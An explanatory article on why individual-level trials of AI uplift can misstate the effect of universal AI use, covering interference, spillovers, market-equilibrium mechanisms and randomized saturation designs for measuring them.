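# Partial-equilibrium bias in trials of AI uplift and harm: from individual effects to effects at universal use

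## What does an individual-level trial of AI measure?

An individual-level trial of AI assigns access to an AI system person by person, usually at random, and compares people with access to people without it. Researchers use such trials to estimate uplift, which is the change in a person's performance that access causes, relative to a stated alternative such as ordinary internet search. During the trial, almost everyone else carries on as before. If a whole profession or country had the same system, competitors would use it too, prices would move and institutions would adapt, so the average effect could be smaller or larger than the trial's estimate, or have the opposite sign. Partial-equilibrium bias is the difference these responses cause between the trial's estimate and the effect of giving everyone access.

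In June and July 2021, an online labour market gave a writing tool to a random half of the 480,948 people who signed up as jobseekers. The tool flagged errors in their profiles and suggested corrections. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) found that it raised a newcomer's chance of getting a job by 8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 percent). That is close to the figure an applicant needs when deciding whether to use the tool, but the platform cannot infer from it how many more people would find work if every applicant had the tool. Some of the extra jobs may have come at the expense of other applicants, which economists call crowd-out, and applicants could not gain this advantage over each other if they all had the tool.

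van Inwegen and colleagues wrote that they "cannot speak to crowd-out effects", though they expected these to be small, since newcomers on the platform compete with established workers. That argument suits a tool that only newcomers have, and it weakens when the established workers get the tool as well. But the effect at universal use need not be zero either. Their explanation of the result is that clear writing helps employers judge ability, and employers who judge better might fill more posts. AI-written cover letters have since given economists a way to look at this directly.

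### Potential outcomes and the no-interference assumption

Statisticians describe what a trial estimates in terms of potential outcomes, an approach that *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021) traces to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each person i has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), her result if she gets access, and Yᵢ(0), her result if she does not. The effect on her is the difference, Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), which nobody can observe because she ends up in only one of the two conditions. A trial can still estimate the average treatment effect, which is the mean of these differences over everyone in the sample. If the trial assigns access at random, the two groups are otherwise the same on average, so the difference between their mean results is an unbiased estimate.

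This notation already contains an assumption. To write Yᵢ(1) is to suppose that a person's result depends on her own assignment and on nobody else's. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, credit this no-interference assumption to David Cox in 1958. Its usual modern form comes from Rubin, who in 1980 made it part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. (The other part of SUTVA requires the treatment to be the same thing for everyone who gets it, which is awkward for an AI system that its developer updates halfway through a trial.)

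The assumption fails when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, which is called interference. Vaccines are the classic case, and *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that one person's risk of infection depends on who else has been vaccinated. With n people there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of access, and in principle each person has a separate outcome under every pattern, so each person in a group of ten has 1,024 potential outcomes. To simplify, researchers commonly assume that only the share of people with access matters, not which people have it. This share is called the saturation.

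### Direct effect, spillover and global treatment effect

Let Y(z, s) be the average outcome of people whose own access is z (1 with the AI system, 0 without it) when a share s of the market has access. Three quantities follow.

Direct effect: D(s) = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

Spillover on people without access: S(s) = Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)

Global treatment effect: G = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The direct effect is what a person gains from her own access while everyone else's access stays fixed. The spillover is the effect on a person without access of other people having it. People with access also receive spillovers, equal to Y(1, s) − Y(1, 0). The global treatment effect is the difference in outcomes between everyone having access and no one having it. It is the sum of the direct effect and the spillover, both at full saturation: G = D(1) + S(1). *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*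 gives the same decomposition for vaccination. Without interference, the spillover is zero, the direct effect is the same at every saturation, and the direct and global effects both equal the ordinary average treatment effect.

Authors use different names for G. The review *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) lists "global average treatment effect" and "total treatment effect". Authors also define the direct effect differently. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) defines it as the effect of treatment when a person has no exposure to other people's treatment, which is D(0) in the notation here. Sävje and colleagues instead average over all the assignments that the experiment could have produced.

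A hypothetical job market shows how much D and G can differ. Suppose 100 applicants compete for a fixed total of 10 jobs, and an applicant with a writing tool is always 1.08 times as likely to be hired as one without it.

| Share of applicants with the tool | Chance of a job with it | Chance of a job without it | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 10.8% | 10.0% | 0.8 points |
| Half | 10.4% | 9.6% | 0.8 points |
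| Almost all | 10.0% | 9.3% | 0.7 points |

A trial at any of these saturations would find an advantage of 8 percent. The global treatment effect is zero, because ten people get jobs whether everybody has the tool or nobody does. Each applicant is still better off keeping the tool, since a lone applicant without it would have only a 9.3 percent chance of getting a job.

The bias has two parts, which a little rearranging brings out:

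D(s) − G = [Y(0, 0) − Y(0, s)] + [Y(1, s) − Y(1, 1)]

The first bracket is what people without the tool have already lost to those who have it. In a trial, this loss lowers the control group's results and makes the treatment look better. The second is what people with the tool will lose once everyone else has it too. At half saturation, each bracket is 0.4 points, and together they account for the whole measured effect. Where users help others, for instance by passing on what they learn, the brackets are negative and the trial understates the effect of universal access.

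In these formulas, s is the share of the whole market that has the tool, not the share of the trial's sample. In the labour-market experiment, half of the newcomers had the tool, but they competed against established workers outside the experiment, so the share among all applicants was lower. A trial can also satisfy the no-interference assumption almost perfectly within its own sample and still miss G. A hundred strangers scattered across a country will hardly affect one another, but the interference that matters would come from the millions who get access later.

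A larger sample does not help either. Hu and colleagues discuss a simple model, based on research on farmers' insurance purchases, in which a person's outcome equals a constant, plus β₂ if she is treated, plus β₃ times the share of her contacts who are treated. The direct effect is β₂ and the global treatment effect is β₂ + β₃. If everyone in a market has the same share of treated contacts, the β₃ term changes outcomes in both arms of a trial equally and cancels out of the comparison.

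The trial still recovers a sound quantity. Sävje and colleagues proved that when interference is limited, the standard estimators converge on the average direct effect in the experiment as researchers ran it, although the usual confidence intervals may be wrong. Munro, Wager and Xu (2023), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, reached a similar result for markets in which people affect each other only through prices. An ordinary trial in such a market recovers the direct effect at current prices, but estimating the rest of the effect requires evidence on how supply and demand respond to price. They also showed that deciding whether to treat slightly more people requires the direct effect plus the effect of each extra treated person on everyone else, while deciding whether to treat everyone requires G.

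### Partial and general equilibrium

The name of the bias comes from economics, where an equilibrium is a state in which prices have settled and buyers want about as much as sellers offer. A partial-equilibrium analysis follows one change and holds the rest of the economy fixed. For example, a family that receives a rent subsidy can afford a better flat at today's rents. But if every eligible family in the city receives the subsidy, rents go up, some of the money goes to landlords, and ineligible families pay more. A general-equilibrium analysis follows these reactions until prices settle again.

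In 1998 the economists Heckman, Lochner and Taber estimated the difference for college tuition in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*. They simulated a tax-funded 500-dollar increase in the tuition subsidy in a model of the United States economy of the mid-1980s. With wages fixed, college attendance rose by 5.3 percent. When wages could adjust, it rose by 0.46 percent, less than a tenth as much. More graduates meant a smaller wage advantage for each of them, and prospective students who foresaw this had less reason to enrol. The policy also raised the wages of people who stayed out of college in either case, because their kind of labour became scarcer.

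These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions about foresight. When Heckman and colleagues modelled students who ignored the coming change in wages, the short-run response was much closer to the partial-equilibrium figure. A trial's estimate may therefore be fairly accurate for the first years of a policy but inaccurate later. They also criticised the wider literature on treatment effects for using the drug trial as its template, because a drug trial assumes that one patient's pill doesn't affect anyone else. In trials of AI, the responses that matter include more than changes in prices and wages. For example, employers may stop trusting polished applications, and the targets of an attack may improve their defences.

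### Contamination, exposure and sampling

Trials of AI can have other flaws, which critics often confuse with the problem of scale. One is contamination, in which members of the control group use the AI they were meant to go without. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from spillover, in which AI affects people indirectly, through conversation or collaboration. One expert interviewed for the paper expected cheating to matter more than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group can seldom get the drug. Good enforcement can limit contamination. In an eight-week trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked language models on the control group's laptops and on the laboratory network. Four of the 76 people in the control group reported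 occasionally using AI for study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

Exposure concerns whether people encounter the treatment in ordinary life as they do in the trial. In the medical experiment behind *Directional AI Advice* (2026), only 17 percent of patients with access to a chatbot used it, and the estimated effects of using it were roughly five times the effects of having access. A laboratory study in which every participant uses the chatbot would estimate something nearer the larger effect, whereas a health service that only offers it should expect the smaller one. In a check for spillovers through doctors, patients without the chatbot had the same clinical outcomes whether or not their doctor had been exposed to patients with it. This suggests that spillovers did not bias the trial, but because so few patients used the chatbot, it is weak evidence about a clinic where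 nearly every patient arrives with AI advice.

The people and tasks in a trial may also be unrepresentative. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that this was a serious problem in its second trial of AI coding tools. In the trial, 57 experienced open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. More developers than in the first trial declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lacked the work on which AI helps most. Developers returning from the first trial were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 percent faster, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered these figures likely underestimates.

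All of these faults distort the estimate of the direct effect, or measure that effect for the wrong people or the wrong kind of use. Researchers can reduce them with stricter controls, more natural settings and better recruitment. A trial without these faults would still have partial-equilibrium bias, because even a perfect estimate of D(s) is not an estimate of G. The faults can also offset that bias. METR's missing tasks lower its estimate, while a bottleneck elsewhere in software production would make the true direct effect larger than the whole industry's gain, so the net error could go either way.

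### Who runs uplift trials, and what rests on them

"Uplift" has several meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts two of them. The research institute RAND uses the word broadly, for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) uses it more narrowly, for the help that AI might give to people who intend harm. OpenAI has also used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, without reference to human participants.

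The best description of the field comes from Paskov and colleagues, who in July and August 2025 interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, one in government and one at an AI company. The interviews covered 16 separate studies, all but one of them randomized trials that compared people who had access to a language model with a control group. Six studies dealt with biology or biological risk, and the others covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine, social science and other fields. Seven aimed at least partly to find out whether AI could enable worst-case misuse by an attacker. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Most teams recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct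 approaches. Trials inside AI companies are probably under-represented, since the interviewees were found largely through one another's recommendations and only one worked for such a company.

A sample of 110 is too small to change the saturation of any sizeable market, so trials of this kind estimate the direct effect at the existing level of AI use. Developers and governments draw on uplift results for larger decisions, such as whether to release a model, what safeguards it needs, and whether it has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate two questions: how well people can use AI for a task today, and how well they would perform some years after a model's launch, once they are much better at using it. The second question is still about individual performance. The interviewees' remedies for interference, such as keeping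 the treatment and control groups physically apart, protect the estimate of the direct effect but do not measure spillovers.

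## Why can the effect change when everyone uses AI?

Rivalry, congestion and falling prices usually make an individual-level trial overstate the global treatment effect. Shared knowledge, and tools that work best when a whole team has them, usually make it understate the effect. Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, so nobody can tell from the trial alone whether its estimate is too high or too low.

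### Fixed prizes and lost signals

When people compete for a fixed number of prizes, as in the imaginary market of 100 applicants for ten jobs, a person with AI can move up the ranking only if someone else moves down. The global treatment effect is therefore zero, or negative if using the AI takes money or effort.

Sellers who want AI search engines to recommend their products compete in this way. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite product descriptions and other documents so that an AI search engine would cite them earlier in its answers. The engine chose among up to ten documents per query, and the researchers varied the share of documents that used a given technique from 10 to 100 percent. The most successful technique put a summary written for language models at the top of the document. When only one retail product had such a summary,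 it rose by 0.36 places on average. The average gain per adopter fell steadily as more products had summaries, and approached zero when all of them did. The researchers measured each gain from the product's position when nobody used the technique, so the gain with one adopter is roughly the effect you would find in an individual-level trial, and the gain with all adopters is the global treatment effect.

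Most of the techniques did not help even a single adopter. Only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject area produced a statistically significant improvement, and none did when the engine used Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of GPT-4o-mini. The evidence that gains shrink therefore comes from two techniques and two kinds of product.

Sometimes the outcome measure alone guarantees a global effect of zero. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews an influential experiment in which Aggarwal and colleagues gave a language model five sources per question, rewrote one of them, and measured how much of the answer drew on each. Adding quotations raised a source's share from 19.3 to 27.2 percent, a relative gain of about 41 percent, and commercial advisers have turned this result into a general promise of visibility. But the five shares always add up to 100 percent,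 so their average is 20 percent whether none of the sources adds quotations or all of them do.

Prizes in business are rarely so fixed, since better marketing can persuade people to buy things they otherwise wouldn't. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in which AI tools raised sales on an online retail platform. The researchers could not fully separate new demand from purchases that customers would have made later or in another category, and warned that the effects might change once competing platforms had similar tools.

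An advantage from using AI can also disappear because people stop relying on the quality that AI improves. Employers can learn about an applicant from a well-written application letter as long as writing one takes skill or effort. The first few applicants to use AI benefit because employers still trust good writing. When most letters are polished, employers give polish less weight, so AI users lose their advantage and so do people who write well unaided. A trial conducted while few applicants use AI therefore overstates the global treatment effect, which may even be negative if employers make worse hiring decisions without the information that letters used to provide.

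### Congestion and bottlenecks

Congestion begins when AI helps people send more work through a shared resource with limited capacity, such as reviewers' time. A few heavy users barely lengthen the queue, but widespread use makes everyone wait longer, including people who don't use AI, and whoever manages the resource may start to ration it. A trial overstates the global effect because the longer queue delays both the AI group and the control group, so the difference between them doesn't include the delay.

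In 2026 this happened at arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and volunteer moderators check what comes in. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that arXiv would limit each submitter to two papers per calendar month from 1 October. Submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" to give arXiv time to improve its moderation and work out good practice for authors who use AI.

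Extra submissions can delay other authors' papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. The cap also limits what AI users can gain, since a researcher whose output rises from one paper a month to four can now submit only two of them. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, pointed out that rejected papers count towards the limit, and argued that moderators' capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month. In practice the cap is looser, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noted. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first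 month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

arXiv attributes the growth to AI only in part. Boboris wrote that AI tools are "helping drive" it by making some aspects of research faster and easier, and gave no share. telescoper went further and blamed AI for most of it. A rough calculation shows that this is possible. From 2016 to 2024 submissions grew by just under 10 percent a year, and at that rate September 2026 would have brought about 24,700. The other 15,600 or so make up about four-fifths of the increase since 2024. But AI has also attracted more people to study it, which would raise submissions even if nobody used AI to write. As 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, while the other categories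 together roughly doubled.

Bottlenecks in a production process can also make the gain from universal use smaller than a trial suggests. Suppose ten analysts each write one report a week, and their manager can check twelve. If one analyst gets AI and writes two, the manager checks both, and a trial finds that AI doubles an analyst's output. If all ten write two, the manager can still check only twelve of the twenty reports, so the team's finished output rises by just 20 percent. Code review can limit software teams in the same way. The bias may shrink over time as firms hire more people for the slow stage or find ways to speed it up with AI.

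### Falling prices and wages

When AI makes workers more productive, the supply of what they sell goes up, and buyers take the extra only at a lower price. Suppose an illustrator sells 10 pictures a month at 50 dollars each, and AI lets her sell 20. If only she has AI, she earns 1,000 dollars instead of 500, so a trial finds a gain of 500. If every illustrator has it and the price falls to 30 dollars, she earns 600, so the global effect on an illustrator's income is a gain of only 100. An illustrator without AI would then earn 300. The trial correctly measures the increase in pictures, but it overstates the gain in income under universal use and leaves out the buyers, who now pay less.

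Munro and colleagues showed that the size of such a spillover depends on how far the treatment shifts the balance of supply and demand, how much the price must move to restore it, and how much a person's outcome depends on the price. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied a market where demand was very responsive to price. They reported that after an image-generating model suddenly leaked, average prices on a leading Chinese platform for commissioned art fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent. These figures appear to be changes in logarithms, because as ordinary percentages they would imply a fifth less revenue (2.21 times the orders at 36 percent of the price). If so, prices fell by about 47 percent and revenue rose by about 75 percent. Artists as a group would then have earned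 more despite the lower prices, though a revenue forecast that ignored the fall in prices would have been far too high.

Wages also depend on decisions made outside a trial. Lichtinger notes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments which give AI to existing workers keep their tasks fixed. Such experiments cannot capture an employer's decision to close a post or not to open one. They also miss the entry of new workers into an occupation that AI has made easier to learn, which would tend to lower pay there. In one well-known study, less experienced customer-support agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour with AI. Wages or job numbers for such agents could still fall once all their employers have the same system.

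### Shared knowledge and shared tools

People who learn to use AI well often pass on what they learn, or build things their colleagues can use. In a trial, some of this help reaches the control group and improves its results. This narrows the gap between the groups, so the trial understates the global treatment effect.

Colleagues may also influence whether people use a tool. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) followed engineers at Microsoft as the company introduced two coding agents, one of them GitHub's Copilot CLI. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were 54 percent higher if at least a quarter of her coworkers had used it in the previous two weeks than if none had. They were 82 percent higher if her direct manager used it. If colleagues' use caused these differences, people will use a tool less in a trial that gives access to scattered individuals than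 in a general rollout. But the comparison is observational, and part of the pattern may have other causes, since engineers on the same team have similar work and instructions.

AI can also reduce the flow of knowledge. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), 248 knowledge workers judged descriptions of work done with and without AI. They were less inclined to ask colleagues for help when the work involved AI, especially for brainstorming. The decline was smaller when the AI was in a shared workspace visible to colleagues. These are stated intentions in imagined situations. If people behave the same way in real offices, a colleague who never uses AI could lose some of the knowledge that coworkers used to share.

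The range of available ideas may also narrow. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites studies of writing, peer review and creative work in which AI use was often associated with less diverse output. AI may help a writer produce a better story than she would have written alone. A trial that scores stories one at a time will record that improvement but miss that readers have less variety to choose from when thousands of writers use the same model. The paper also cites theoretical work by Taitler and Ben-Porat, who found that generative AI can lower overall welfare on platforms that depend on human contributions. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer.

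Some tools are more useful to each person when their colleagues have them too. For example, a team can replace a meeting with an AI summary only if everyone is willing to read the summary instead. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe et al., 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings. Access cut the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7, but did not significantly change their time in meetings. Dillon and colleagues think this is because workers can change how they handle email on their own, but need their coworkers' agreement to change meetings. The median worker had only one close coworker with Copilot.

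They then compared workers with an above-median and a below-median share of close coworkers who had access. Copilot shortened the completion time of jointly edited documents by 54 hours in the above-median group and by 18 hours in the below-median group, but neither this difference nor any other between the groups was statistically significant. This null result is weak evidence against a team effect, because even in the above-median group only 37 percent of close coworkers had Copilot on average. If the tool changes how a team works only when nearly everyone has it, this experiment could not have detected the change.

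### Adaptation by opponents

A fraudster or hacker who is among the first to use AI faces defences designed to stop attackers without it. As more attackers use AI, defenders recognise the new methods, improve their filters and warn one another, so each attacker gains less from it. A trial against today's defences then overstates uplift at universal use. Such a trial can also understate uplift, at least for a time. If attacks multiply faster than defenders can respond, each attack may become more likely to succeed.

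### A linear model of saturation

A simple equation can represent all these mechanisms. Let W be 1 for a person with access and 0 for a person without it, and let S now stand for saturation. The average outcome is

Y = a + bW + cS + dWS

Here a is the outcome when nobody has AI, and b is what the very first user gains. The coefficient c is the change for a person without AI as saturation goes from 0 to 1, and d is the change in the value of a person's own access over the same range. A trial compares two groups at the same saturation:

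With access: a + b + cS + dS

Without access: a + cS

Trial's estimate: b + dS

The term cS cancels out. For the global treatment effect, W and S go from 0 to 1 together:

Global treatment effect: (a + b + c + d) − a = b + c + d

Partial-equilibrium bias: (b + dS) − (b + c + d) = −c − d(1 − S)

| Case | b | c | d | S | Trial's estimate | Global treatment effect | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
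| Pure contest | 10 | −10 | 0 | any | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Helpful spillovers | 10 | 5 | 0 | any | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Complementary tools | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 10 | −5.4 |

In a pure contest, people without AI lose exactly what the first user gains, so universal use achieves nothing. With helpful spillovers, universal access is worth 15. A trial finds a gain of 10 in both markets, so its results alone can't distinguish them. With complementary tools, colleagues' access makes AI more valuable to people who have it but doesn't affect those who don't, and a trial at 10 percent saturation finds less than half of the eventual gain. In the illustrators' case, other people's access both affects incomes directly and changes the value of having AI, with b = 500, c = −200 and d = −200. A trial at very low saturation would overestimate the effect of universal use on their incomes by 400 dollars.

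The bias is zero when c = −d(1 − S). This holds if there is no interference, so that c and d are both zero, or if c is zero and everyone else in the market already has access (S = 1). In any other case, c and d(1 − S) must happen to cancel. For example, with b = 4, c = −3, d = 6 and S = 0.5, the trial effect and the global effect are both 7, but they differ at any other saturation. If c is not zero, a bias of −c remains even when S is 1.

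A larger sample only makes the estimate of b + dS more precise. In the pure contest, if individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 30, a trial with 100 people split evenly between the groups has a standard error of 6. A typical 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about −2 to 22, which happens to include the true global effect of zero. With 10,000 people, the standard error is 0.6 and the interval runs from about 9 to 11, which excludes zero.

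Determining the linear model's four coefficients takes trials at two saturations, because a trial at one saturation yields only two averages. Measuring the effects of small changes around the current saturation is less useful. Munro and colleagues note that the direct effect plus the effect of a person's treatment on everyone else approximates the global treatment effect, but only to first order. In the linear model this sum is b + c + 2dS. For the complementary tools at 10 percent saturation it is 5.2, still far below the global effect of 10.

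The effect of AI on output may not grow in proportion to the number of people using it. Suppose a manager can check twelve reports a week and has ten analysts who each write one. If two analysts double their output with AI, the manager can still check every report. An experiment comparing teams with zero, one and two AI users would therefore find no interference, and extrapolating from its results would wrongly suggest that giving AI to all ten analysts would double the team's output.

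## How does a randomized saturation design measure spillovers?

A randomized saturation design shows how an effect changes with saturation by randomizing twice. Researchers randomly assign a saturation to each group, then randomly assign people within the group to treatment at that rate. Hudgens and Halloran set out the design's statistical theory in 2008. Researchers in economics, education, political science and public health now use it often, according to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2022).

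### Two stages of randomization

Researchers divide people into clusters, such as towns or schools. They randomly assign each cluster a saturation, which is the share of its members to be treated, from a fixed list such as 0, 50 and 100 percent. They then choose that share of the cluster's members at random and treat them. Randomizing at both stages makes towns with different saturations similar on average, as well as treated and untreated people within the same town.

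*Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi, 2022) points out that two common designs are special cases of the randomized saturation design. If every cluster has the same saturation, the design is an individual-level trial run separately in each cluster. If every cluster is at either 0 or 100 percent, it is a cluster-randomized trial, which measures the global treatment effect but not how much of it comes from people's own access. Neither can measure spillovers, which requires at least two saturations, with at least one strictly between 0 and 100 percent.

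The design rests on two assumptions. The first, called partial interference, is that treatment affects only people in the same cluster. The second, a common simplification, is that the treatment of others in the cluster matters only through the share of them who are treated. In an experiment with 100 clusters of ten people, these assumptions reduce the number of potential outcomes for each person from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 20. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, need only a weaker version of the second assumption, in which it may matter which people are treated in a particular cluster but not on average.

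### Which comparison measures which effect

Suppose researchers give a pricing tool to market traders in a large number of separate towns and record each trader's weekly sales.

| Saturation of the town | Traders with the tool | Traders without it | All traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 56 | 47 | 51.5 |
| 100% | 51 | – | 51 |

Each pair of averages gives a different effect:

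| Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| With and without the tool, both at 50% | 56 − 47 = 9 | Direct effect at 50% saturation |
| Without the tool, at 50% and at 0% | 47 − 50 = −3 | Spillover on traders without the tool |
| With the tool at 50%, without it at 0% | 56 − 50 = 6 | A user's gain compared with a town that has no tool |
| With the tool, at 100% and at 50% | 51 − 56 = −5 | What users lose when everyone else gets the tool |
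| All traders, at 50% and at 0% | 51.5 − 50 = 1.5 | Total effect of giving the tool to half the town |
| All traders, at 100% and at 0% | 51 − 50 = 1 | Global treatment effect |

An individual-level trial in the half-treated towns would find a gain of 9, but giving everyone the tool raises sales by only 1. The partial-equilibrium bias of 8 consists of the 3 that non-users have already lost and the 5 that users will lose once everyone has the tool. Baird and colleagues call such effects diversionary, because part of what treated people gain is taken from their neighbours. In this example, giving the tool to half the traders raises total sales more than giving it to all of them.

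The 50 in the first row comes from towns where nobody has the tool. Baird and colleagues call people in such clusters pure controls, to distinguish them from untreated people who have treated neighbours. Without pure controls, the researchers would have only the averages 56, 47 and 51. They might then compare the fully treated towns with the untreated traders elsewhere and report an effect of 4, four times the true effect. They could not use the linear saturation model to estimate the missing average either, because three averages cannot determine its four coefficients.

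Researchers in the Indian state of Karnataka offered public health insurance to households in 436 villages. Jiang and colleagues report that each village was assigned a saturation of 50, 70 or 90 percent. The researchers could test whether insurance became less valuable as more neighbours had it, for instance because local hospitals filled up. But the experiment had no pure controls, so they could not compare these villages with one where the programme had made no offers. Sometimes pure controls do not exist because some people in every cluster already have the treatment. Baird and colleagues suggest measuring effects relative to that starting level. For an AI system already in wide use, the experiment would then estimate the effect of going from today's saturation to full saturation.

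Clusters at 100 percent saturation contain no untreated people, so researchers cannot use them to measure the direct effect at full saturation. To find out whether a trader would still benefit from the tool once nearly everyone else had it, they would need some towns at perhaps 90 percent.

The saturation that researchers assign can also differ from the true saturation. Baird and colleagues cite an experiment by Giné and Mansuri, who sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80 percent of that sample, so only 20 percent of the neighbourhood's households were treated.

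### The regression

Researchers usually estimate all these effects at once with a regression that has a separate coefficient for each combination of treatment and saturation:

Y = β₀ + Σ β₁ₛ Tₛ + Σ β₂ₛ Uₛ + ε

Here Tₛ is 1 for a treated person in a cluster at saturation s, Uₛ is 1 for an untreated person in such a cluster, and each is 0 otherwise. The sums run over every saturation above zero. The constant β₀ is the average among pure controls, and ε is whatever the other terms do not explain. With the traders' data, β₀ is 50, and the coefficients at 50 percent saturation are 6 for users and −3 for non-users, so the direct effect at that saturation is 6 − (−3) = 9. The global treatment effect is the coefficient for users at 100 percent saturation, which is 1.

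Baird and colleagues warn that the difference between two pooled coefficients, one for all treated people and one for all untreated people in treated clusters, has no natural interpretation. Most treated people live in high-saturation clusters and most untreated people in low-saturation ones, so the coefficients average over different mixtures of saturations. If the traders' experiment had equal numbers of equally large towns at each saturation, the pooled coefficients would be about 2.7 and −3. Their difference, 5.7, is not the direct effect at any saturation. Researchers can correct this by giving more weight to people whose treatment status is rare in clusters with their saturation.

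### The cost in precision

People in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes even when they do not affect each other. For example, a factory closure or a good harvest changes every trader's sales in a town. The intracluster correlation, r, measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. It ranges from 0, when people in the same cluster are no more alike than people from different clusters, to 1, when everyone in a cluster has the same outcome and sampling a second person from it adds no information.

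Under the assumptions of Baird and colleagues, the standard error of the global treatment effect, from clusters at 0 and 100 percent, satisfies

SE² = (V / mC) × [1 + (m − 1)r] × (1/f₀ + 1/f₁)

where V is the total variance of outcomes, C is the number of clusters, m is the number of people in each, and f₀ and f₁ are the shares of clusters at 0 and 100 percent. The term in square brackets is the design effect. It is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, compared with the same number of unrelated people.

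With 100 clusters of ten people and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 1,000 people give about as much precision as 526 unrelated people. With ten clusters of 100 people, the design effect is 10.9, and the same 1,000 people give only about as much precision as 92 unrelated people. Recruiting more people in each cluster soon adds little. With 100 clusters and r = 0.1, even an unlimited number of people per cluster would give no more precision than 1,000 unrelated people.

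Estimates of the direct effect don't have this problem, because anything that raises or lowers outcomes across a whole town affects its treated and untreated people alike and cancels out of the comparison. If researchers treated half the people in each of those 100 clusters of ten, the standard error of the direct effect would be about 0.06 standard deviations of the outcome. If they treated everyone in half of the clusters and no one in the rest, the standard error of the global treatment effect would be 0.087. The second experiment would need roughly twice as many clusters to match the precision of the first. An individual-level trial therefore needs a smaller sample, but it estimates the direct effect rather than the global treatment effect.

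### Choosing the saturations

With a fixed number of clusters, each extra saturation leaves fewer clusters at the others. Baird and colleagues calculated how much this reduces precision for 100 clusters of ten people with r = 0.1. The standard errors below are in standard deviations of the outcome. The third and fourth columns are for average effects compared with pure controls, and the last is for the rate at which the spillover on untreated people changes as saturation rises from 0 to 100 percent.

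| Design | Saturations, with share of clusters | Effect on the treated | Spillover on the untreated | Slope of that spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-randomized trial | 0% (50), 100% (50) | 0.087 | – | – |
| One intermediate saturation | 0% (45), 50% (55) | 0.097 | 0.097 | – |
| Best for slopes alone | 13% (50), 87% (50) | – | – | 0.191 |
| Compromise | 0% (28), 21% (33), 88% (39) | 0.104 | 0.109 | 0.192 |
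| Five equal groups | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% (20 each) | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.240 |

A researcher who only wants to know whether spillovers exist does best with pure controls and a single intermediate saturation. Measuring only how spillovers change with saturation requires two widely spaced intermediate saturations and no pure controls, but this design cannot estimate the global treatment effect. The compromise design minimizes the sum of the three standard errors in its row and the standard error of the slope for treated people. These standard errors are best cases, because averages over several saturations become less precise if the effects differ between saturations.

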